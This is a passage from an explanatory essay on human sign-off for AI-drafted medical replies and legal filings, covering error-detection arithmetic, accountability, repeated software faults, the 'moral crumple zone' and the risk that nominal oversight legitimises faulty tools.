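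Utah's design is good in several ways. The treatments are mild by the standards of prescription drugs, the list is short, and the review loosens gradually. Its weakness is that a clean record can come from a good AI system or from poor reviewers. Including a few test cases with known errors among the first 100 would help show which.

### What approval does besides catching errors

One reason for institutions to require a person's approval, even when she misses most errors, is that it assigns responsibility. If a lawyer signs a filing that cites invented court decisions, the court knows whom to fine. Without a signature, the lawyer might blame the software, the software company might blame the lawyer's prompt, and the client would have to work out who was responsible.

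Responsibility can also prevent errors before the review begins. A lawyer who has read about Schwartz may research the next brief in a legal database, and a physician who must sign a reply may decide not to use AI for a child who sounds seriously ill. In the formula, this lowers q and leaves d unchanged. If such choices halved the clinic's share of faulty drafts from 4% to 2%, the number of patients receiving a serious error would fall from 28 to 14 a month. To get the same result through better checking alone, the physicians would have to raise their detection rate from 30% to 65%. Accountability may also improve the checking, as Le and Kunz's experiments suggest.

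Even a careless reviewer will also stop gross failures, such as a blank page or a reply in the wrong language. Software faults tend to repeat, which gives reviewers many chances to notice them. Suppose an update causes the system to attach the wrong patient's test results to 50 drafts, and each reviewer has only a 10% chance of noticing. If they review independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%. Reviewers who are unreliable at stopping any single error can therefore be good at detecting a fault that affects many drafts, provided that someone acts on the first complaint. One physician who reviewed all 50 drafts would be less likely to detect it, since whatever made her miss the first mistake would probably make her miss the next.

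These are good reasons to keep a human signature, but each has a limit. Deterrence works only if missed errors are later discovered, as false citations often are but bad medical advice may not be. Holding someone responsible is unfair if she couldn't have done the job. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system she had little control over a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. A hospital treats a physician this way if it gives her 20 seconds per draft and then disciplines her for missing an error.

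A signature can also make an institution willing to use a system it would otherwise reject. In 2022 the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't provide that oversight, and that the policies lend legitimacy to faulty tools. A clinic that would never send unreviewed replies from a model with a 4% rate of serious errors might accept the model if a physician approves each reply. If she catches 30% of the errors, the clinic has accepted a 2.8% rate, probably without anyone calculating it.
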